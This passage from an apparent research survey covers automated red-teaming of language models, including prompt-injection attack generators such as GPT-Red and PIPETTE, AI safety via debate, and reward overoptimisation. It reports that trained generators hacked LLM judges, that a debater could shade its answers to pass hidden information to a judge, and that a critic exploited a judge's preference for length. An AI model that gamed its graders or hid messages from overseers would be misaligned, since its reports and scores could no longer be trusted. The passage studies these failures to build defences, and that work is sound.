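Here z is the instruction that the generator π receives, x is the attack it writes, y is the target's answer, R(y) is the grader's score, and the λs are weights. The term with λ_E rewards the generator for writing what it was unlikely to write, much like the bonus that Dai and colleagues used in reasoning training. Randomness alone adds little, because a policy can choose at random among a handful of old attacks for ever. The B terms therefore compare each attack with all those the generator has written so far in training. One is the overlap in short word sequences, with a minus sign. For the other, an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, turns each attack into a vector φ(x), and the bonus is

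B(x) = − Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x′) )

summed over all earlier attacks x′. The bonus shrinks as near-copies of an attack accumulate, just as a curiosity bonus shrinks in a part of a game that the agent has already explored.

The new objective drew toxic responses from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about as often as the old one did, and its attacks were more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, it also found more successful attacks. It even drew toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 that had been heavily trained to avoid them. Rewarding variety in the target's responses, an idea from another group, increased the variety of the attacks much less. A weakness of the evaluation is that it measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, the same kinds of score that the new objective rewards.

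Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a two-step method that starts with a language model writing a long and varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for grading the target's response. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, for example, the question is whether the response does so. The grader's probability of "yes" is the attacker's reward for success. Rule-based rewards of this kind made it possible to grade prompt injection, in which text from a web page or other outside source carries instructions that the user never gave. General classifiers can't grade these attacks because the same response may be right for one user and wrong for another, so the grader needs the attacker's goal.

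In the second step the generator attacks the same goal several times in a row, five times in training and ten in testing, with its earlier attempts in view. From the second attempt on, the reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_difference × R_length

R_difference is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the factors multiply, an attack earns very little if it fails or closely copies an earlier attempt. R_length penalises long attacks, since generators had raised their diversity scores by adding arbitrary text. In one version, Beutel and colleagues also removed the embedding directions that represent the goals, so that the comparison would measure differences in style rather than topic.

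They tested the methods by trying to draw unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo, training each generator three times. Higher diversity scores in this table mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty terms of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
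| Generated goals, single attempts | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing style only | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

When rewarded only for success, the generator nearly always succeeded, but its outputs were nearly all repeats. The newer methods succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more variety, although results differed widely between runs, especially for the novelty terms.

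These success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When responses were graded on whether they met the assigned goal, the rate was 15% for single attempts, 3% for repeated attempts and close to zero for the older methods. The generators had mostly produced attacks that drew whatever unsafe response was easiest to get, regardless of the goal. Those responses are still failures worth having for anyone who wants every failure, but the attacks lacked much of the variety in the list of goals. In prompt injection, where the only reward for success was for achieving the assigned goal, the trained generators achieved it in 32 to 42% of attempts.

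### GPT-Red and targets that fight back

Wallace and colleagues get varied attacks mainly by using targets that keep improving. Once a target learns to resist an attack, the generator no longer gets a reward for it and has to find another.

Each round of training starts with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or writing code, and one of several target models. The system chooses a point where outside text enters the task and gives the generator a harmful goal. The generator can try attacks on the target, read the results and revise before submitting a final version. Automatic checks then test whether the attack keeps to the rules, which usually allow a change to a single tool response or to a few files without special privileges. The generator earns a reward if its attack is valid and the target pursues the harmful goal. Invalid attacks earn zero, even if they work.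 The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, because a target that refused everything would resist attacks but be useless. Both models then update on their results.

The number of targets mattered. In early runs with one target, the generator often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training only the generator, without updating the target, also produced narrow attacks, which did worse on targets not used in training. When there are many targets, each robust to different things, no single attack works on all of them. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the single-target or generator-only comparisons.

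OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, compares the model with human red-teamers on a copy of an earlier prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, although it had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. Some of the gap comes from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did considerably better with access. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

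OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, much as researchers have long trained image classifiers on adversarial examples. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered one class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

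These figures are good evidence that rewarding a generator for failures can lead to repairs. It is less clear how far the repairs extend beyond GPT-Red's own attacks, because the 0.05% figure covers attacks by the same generator that supplied the training data. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in these tests, and some of the recorded failures were due to noisy grading. It also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, after a person corrected one grading error, but those attacks targeted older models.

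### How the attacks narrow

Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks largely by reading them. In November 2026, Chris Tava tracked the loss of variety from one update to the next in two studies of small open models.

Tava's measure compares the spread of a generator's attacks before and after training. The generator writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and the spread is the average distance between attacks on the same request, calculated with an embedding model. The spread after training, divided by the spread before, is the share that the generator has kept. In Tava's first study, the target was trained alongside the generator, with one update for every two of the generator's, and the generator was rewarded only for successful attacks. Three runs of 24 generator updates kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the spread, while the typical success rate in training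 rose from about 4% to 40%. In two of the runs, the spread grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before shrinking.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then compared a frozen target with a co-trained one.

| Condition | Spread kept after 12 updates | Spread kept after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 0.552 |
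| Co-trained target, generator's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Letting the target adapt delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. Halving the learning rate preserved more of the spread, partly because the generator also took longer to become effective.

Judging by the records, the reward is the likely source. In all 72 updates of the first study, the successful attacks resembled one another more than the full set of attacks did. A new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the nearest earlier attack had succeeded, whether or not the target had changed in between. By the end of the second study, more than 80% of the training attacks on the co-trained target began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%.

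This last comparison creates a problem for the view that every failure is worth finding. The attacks that the generator had almost stopped writing still worked about half the time, and each success exposed a failure that a tester would want to know about. A difference of about ten points apparently led a reward based only on success to steer training away from these attacks.

The same results are only weak evidence against the method behind GPT-Red. Each update of Tava's target took about twelve optimisation steps, and 57 to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded at the end. The target never became resistant to the dominant attack, so the generator could keep using it. Tava also used one target, whereas GPT-Red faced many, and ran each condition only once. Two of the runs had identical settings through the second update, yet their spreads already differed by 0.16 by then.

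### When more successes don't give a better defence

A tester who planned to train on every attack might not mind repetition, as long as each extra success helped a little. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They ran two existing prompt-injection generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 training tasks. They then trained fresh copies of the models on each generator's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of the model's own behaviour on clean inputs.

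Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues tested the defences on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training, two of which could make about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the number of these tasks on which the most successful of the three methods broke the defence. The last column is for a third generator, PIPETTE, which He and colleagues built themselves.

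| Model and defence training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was the larger of the first two on both models, and it gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But 40 tasks is a small sample. Two of those three differences are only one and two tasks, and in the fourth setup PISmith's collection gave the stronger defence by one task. Only the first row shows a large gap, with a p-value of about 0.06 in a simple test that treats the two results as independent samples. On Llama-8B the collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671. The safer conclusion is that 2,850 extra successes brought no clear improvement for Qwen3-4B, and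 He and colleagues don't need the stronger claim that the extra successes did harm.

They suspect that the extra successes came from applying the same few strategies to more tasks, and they designed PIPETTE to avoid this. One language model explains in general terms how each successful attack diverts the target. An algorithm condenses thousands of these explanations into a dictionary of recurring strategies, and another language model rates how fully the dictionary accounts for a new attack. With that rating, ES, on a scale from 0 to 1, PIPETTE's generator earns an additional reward:

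r = success × (1 − ES)

A successful attack earns 0.1 if the dictionary explains it almost completely (0.9) and 0.8 if the dictionary explains it poorly (0.2). A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary at intervals during training and keep the old entries, so a new strategy soon loses its bonus and an abandoned one doesn't regain it.

PIPETTE collected more attacks than RL-Hammer or PISmith, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama-8B, and its collections gave the best defence in all four setups. A large collection is therefore not a handicap in itself. He and colleagues also built dictionaries from each generator's attacks at successive stages of training and tested how well the dictionaries explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, the rating levelled off at about 0.20 with RL-Hammer's attacks, stopped rising or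 fell with PISmith's, and reached about 0.60 with PIPETTE's.

This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, and the three collections differ in size and in how the generators sampled their attacks. He and colleagues say they have not shown that poor coverage is the only cause. They also attacked only the original models, so their search would have missed any weaknesses that appear after defence training.

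### Counting kinds of failure

Any reward for variety needs a way to tell two attacks apart, and the usual measures compare their text. Such a measure can miss a large loss of variety. In two conditions of Tava's second study, the embedding spread fell by almost half, while the measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its early value. Attacks on the same request shared few such sequences to begin with, so the score started near its maximum and stayed there as the attacks converged on one opening.

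A generator can also raise these scores directly. RL-Hammer's developers found, according to He and colleagues, that their generator earned diversity rewards by changing letter case and wording or by adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same strategy. When Beutel and colleagues tested the novelty terms of Hong and colleagues, the attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high diversity scores.

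Embeddings are an improvement on word overlap, but details of the task, such as names and account numbers, can dominate the comparison of whole texts. Sorting attacks into families can miss a loss of variety within families. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of families became more even during training, while the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

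Some developers now count attack techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) reports variety of technique as a separate result and describes another system that counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Google's red-teaming process for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, according to the same paper, but Google has not published its list of strategies or any coverage figures. When a language model decides what counts as a new technique, as in PIPETTE, that model is another judge whose quirks the generator can exploit.

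A sturdier definition would group attacks by the repair that stops them. If training the target on one attack also stops a second, the two exposed the same defect, even if they look different. If the second attack still works, it points to something the first repair did not fix. He and colleagues come close to this test when they compare trained models, but they compare whole collections of attacks rather than individual ones.

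## The view that an opponent makes the judge's verdict track the truth

Adding a second model to check an exploitable grader doesn't solve the problem, because the generator can exploit the second model too. Supporters of debate accept that a clever enough generator can sway a judge, so they reward an equally able opponent for exposing its tricks. A trick then gets no reward if the opponent can show the judge that it is a trick. The best strategy is to say something the opponent can't refute. If that holds, training against a fallible judge is safe, even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

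### The game

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two debaters compete for the judge's verdict, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss. The rules don't assign either debater a false answer, and both may give the same answer. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Because each statement rebuts the one before, the debate follows only one line of the possible arguments and never covers the beaches or the weather. For that line to represent the others, the judge has to apply stricter rules than people usually do. A debater loses if one flaw is exposed, even if their other points were good, or if they switch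 to Hawaii halfway through.

### What a weak judge can decide

The hope rests on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can settle only the questions it can compute, a class called P. If Alice may supply a statement x, H can settle any question where a "yes" has a short, checkable proof, the class NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when

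there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. Irving and colleagues halve the range of numbers at each step, but splitting it into ten parts makes a shorter example. There are 25 primes up to 100, and Alice claims 26. She has to give a count for each block of ten numbers, and her counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Suppose she claims two primes between 91 and 100, where there is only one, and Bob points to that block. Alice must now say which of its numbers are prime, and she names 91 and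 97. Bob points to 91, the judge finds that it is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no error to point to. The judge has added up ten counts, read one list and tested one number instead of a hundred. Each further level multiplies the range by ten and adds only one more sum, so six levels cover a million numbers.

The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must inspect. In one protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob gives the location of an alleged error. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn the location and 3 more to check the step. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters.

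### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tried the game on small images of handwritten digits. They trained the judge, a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, on randomly chosen non-black pixels and froze it before the debates. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a total of four or six pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could deceive the judge only by choosing which ones to show. The debaters needed no training, because a search chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge.

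In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. The liar played nine games per image, one for each false digit, and needed to win only one of them to be counted as the winner. In a version easier for the liar, it named no digit and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The table shows how often the judge was right.

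| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Letting the debaters choose the pixels accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and less than a third with four. The rest comes from making the liar commit to a single digit, so the honest debater has only that digit to rule out.

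Most of the lies that worked passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. The debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest one could not show the judge a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke. An opponent can correct the judge only if the rules let it show the flaw. The win rate also doesn't show why the honest debater won. Like the liar, it searched against the frozen judge, so it may have won some games by exploiting quirks that happened to favour the truth.

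### Arguments that nobody can fault

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the wrong block because he can count the primes in it. The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters have this kind of ability on every question, but a real debater may be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described this problem after experiments in which people debated physics questions. In what it calls an obfuscated argument, a few bad steps make a long argument invalid, and neither debater can locate them.

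Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number 2,048 bits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors of such a number in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any prime factors can split the claim at some number X, arguing that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but knowing which to attack, here and at every later split, would amount to factoring the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct proof. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and nearly every step that the judge might check is correct.

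Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw therefore proves little. The physics arguments worried them more, because the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of these had reached 20 to 30 steps with much still unwritten. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. The evidence is worked examples rather than a measured failure rate, but it shows that people can build such arguments outside cryptography.

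The original hope was that debaters could vouch for arguments exponentially longer than anything they could write down. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can vouch only for arguments that are short enough for random checks of their steps to find a flaw, or that remain correct unless they contain many flaws. Later replies to the problem work within much the same limits, relying either on a written-out argument or on one that can tolerate a few flaws.

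### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step behind her answer in a form that people could check. Her opponent, Bob, names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Any flaw lies in a text that Bob can read in full, so an honest debater can win in polynomial time even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. Each side may also question separate copies of the other, which can't coordinate their answers.

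People don't always agree, so another version has Alice state probabilities. In an example about caffeine and learning, she might say that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if their share is close enough to 75%. Small errors could still add up over a long argument, and the proof therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to them:

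change in P(final answer is yes) < K × largest change in any one judgement

If K is 2, shifting every human judgement by up to one percentage point changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than two points. The number of judgements needed then depends on K², not on the length of the argument. Even for K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol require millions of samples of the disputed judgement, though they were presumably chosen more for the proof than for practical use.

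The larger difficulty is writing out a version of a model's computation that people could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this version can be far too long for the model to produce even when the computation itself is quite short.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

To avoid writing everything out, debaters have to go back to splitting a claim and following one branch, which is where obfuscation arises. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but give Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that his figure for it is too low or too high. At the last level, where the judge supplies the answer, she earns

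r = b · (t − p)

where b is +1 for a bet on "too low" and −1 for "too high", t is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and p is Bob's probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. At earlier levels, a similar bet compares Bob's figures for the subclaims with his previous figure for the claim they support, so contradicting himself costs him.

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw by giving each subclaim a probability of 90% and holding that the ten can't all be true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

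The trouble is that he can give the same figures when all ten subclaims are true. He has then rejected a true conclusion outright, yet Alice can win only 0.1 from him on whichever subclaim she picks. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. To test for it, replace the true answers to the subclaims with random ones, in any way that leaves each answer wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of doing this, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε:

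if P(answer i is wrong) ≤ ε for every i, then P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε

The errors may be correlated, as they were in Bob's figures, and the limit has to hold even for the worst correlation. The limit applies to the estimator's probabilities, not to the judge's answers, which the theory assumes are correct.

When all subclaims count equally, ρ is the number of supporting subclaims divided by the smallest number whose failure would overturn the conclusion.

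| Argument | Supporting subclaims | Failures that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps that must all hold | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |

With d levels of splitting, an honest prover that has a stable split and can answer all its subclaims earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions answered correctly, plus a small margin. Honesty therefore earns more reward, but when ρ or d is large, the difference is so small that it would be hard to detect in training.

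The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds even for unstable arguments, but the method is less useful for them, because a true claim loses if every way of splitting it into smaller claims is fragile. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one bad step invalidates a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with a program instead.

The theorem's first version defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. A version from July 2026 instead uses the separate probability of each answer, as above. The corrected theorem still has serious limits. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It assumes the estimator can adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed, so the authors recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q) for q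 subclaims. That factor is already about a billion for ten subclaims, and 99 studies would be infeasible. Finally, the proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, which nobody could run on a question too hard to check. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the three people who found the error, removes some of these limits with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the split is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim to pursue.

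Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support her, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 are then false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. Eleven independent picks raise that chance to 96%. If she had claimed 50 of 99, Bob might have had to check all 50, and the rules let him win by pointing out how fragile that claim is. With three levels of splitting and ρ = 4, a random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, even though 99 subclaims at each level make nearly a million paths. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

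Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgements as a black box can do much better. If the best way of splitting a claim has stability ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to find a flaw. This result makes Barnes and Christiano's limit more exact. Debate can handle long arguments if they are sturdy, but better rules alone won't make it work for fragile ones.

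Bob's strategy in this game is little more than spot-checking, so it is unclear how much the opponent contributes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a judge can verify a computation by questioning a single model, provided that the result would survive a small share of wrong answers. Their method needs an exact description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. Even so, when an argument is sturdy enough for debate to handle, that sturdiness may explain much of the accuracy that supporters credit to the opponent.

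### What the theory takes for granted about the judge

In all these theorems, the judge's answers to the smallest questions define what is true. A verdict counts as correct if it matches what the judge would conclude after considering every step, so a perfect debate reproduces any mistake the judge makes about a step. The doubly-efficient protocol allows the judge's answers to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

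Irving and colleagues worried from the start about people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or finding out which questions people can't judge reliably and avoiding them.

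Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge learns from the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments, and can choose among them for another purpose. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, Alice's probabilities only have to be approximately right. She can shade each one slightly without risking the verdict, and over many rounds she can use the shading to convey a lot of information to the judge about a matter that wasn't under debate. Holland and colleagues propose a check for persistent small deviations, which limits this but gives the judge more work.

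Debate can still work with a biased judge if the bias helps both debaters equally. The bias becomes a problem when it favours one role, or favours false answers over true ones, and no theorem can rule that out for a particular judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies this by rewriting debate turns in different styles while keeping their evidence and conclusions fixed. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with no word limit learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer text and won on almost every problem.

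## The view that optimisation against a judge finds its errors first

Debate relies on an opponent to expose the judge's errors. Sceptics doubt that any such safeguard removes the underlying problem, which is that a generator earns reward for the judge's reaction, whatever caused it. Training reinforces whatever produces a strong reaction most easily. Exploiting the judge's errors is often easier than making a real discovery, because a discovery usually takes work and impresses the judge on one question, while a single trick may work on every question.

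### Choosing the best of many

Suppose that 1% of a generator's candidates are real finds, which the judge scores at 0.8. Another 1% trip a quirk and score 0.95, although they are worthless. The rest are ordinary and score below 0.8. Someone who reads candidates at random meets finds and quirks equally often. Picking the highest score among n independent candidates returns a quirk whenever the n include one, and a find only when they include a find and no quirk:

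P(quirk) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

P(find) = 0.99ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ

| Candidates | Best one is a quirk | Best one is a find | Best one is ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.004% | almost never |

With ten candidates, finds turn up almost nine times as often as in random reading, so the method looks successful. Their share peaks at 25% with about 69 candidates, then collapses as more are added. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, for the same reason that it makes red-teaming attacks repetitive. Here the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a quirk rather than a find by 4.5 when the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, and by about 1,800 when the weight is 0.02.

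This result depends on the quirk scoring higher than the find. If the quirk scored 0.75 instead, the best of 1,000 candidates would almost always be a find. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters much less than its accuracy among the outputs it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the same point about graders of language models. Rare quirks are also hard to notice in advance. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers the quirk, a person who reads 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it, but the best of 10,000 will trigger it 63% of the time.

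The early improvement isn't guaranteed either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes the exact effect of selection for two faulty judges and a few possible outputs. The first judge overrates bad outputs that are rare. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. The second judge overrates a common output, and the true reward falls from the start.

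### A reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller models to predict its preferences. They then optimised generators against one of these smaller judges and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

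Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best of n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model. The constant a sets how strongly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own a and b. For best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak comes at a distance of 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and the gain falls to zero at a distance of 4, which takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). The smaller judge's own score kept rising past the peak, so it didn't show when the true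 reward began to fall.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller b, so the true reward fell more slowly. With a generator five times as large, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is evidence against the worry that stronger generators exploit a judge sooner, though they compared only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

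Random noise in the judge would not explain the fall. Let X be the true reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, so that the judge's score is X + Z. The expected true reward of an output with a given score is then

E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[score]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward, so true reward never goes down. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that independent errors don't lower true reward as long as very large errors are rare enough. It suggests that true reward falls in practice because error and quality are related. For instance, if the judge can overrate only middling outputs, selecting hard for a high score returns middling outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction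 by writing a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and it defines reward hacking as optimisation pressure building up on the bias.

The sceptical case therefore needs a judge whose errors are systematic, not just noisy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the judge's behaviour far from its training data. For example, a judge trained on examples where longer answers won may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

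All of this evidence is about judges that grade quality, as the graders in red teaming and debate do. It applies to curiosity bonuses and solver uncertainty only by analogy.

### The same pattern with newer judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria to check. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. That score then fell to an average of 28% over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The single-player baseline in the debate study by Kenton and colleagues also earned more reward as its accuracy fell.

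In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked how much of each new gain was false. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
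| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the gains under the weak judge came from exploiting its mistakes. In medicine, though, most of the early gains were sound by this measure, which suggests that the model made real improvements first and turned to exploiting the judge's errors as those improvements ran out. The strong judge's results also show that the share of gains that comes from errors doesn't have to grow.

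### Deceiving the second judge as well

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring is harder to exploit. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the reference judge. Smaller models learned to reproduce its scores, some by reasoning first and others by scoring immediately. Three generators then trained against these smaller judges.

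Every generator trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually hacked it. The training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum, while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, because the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

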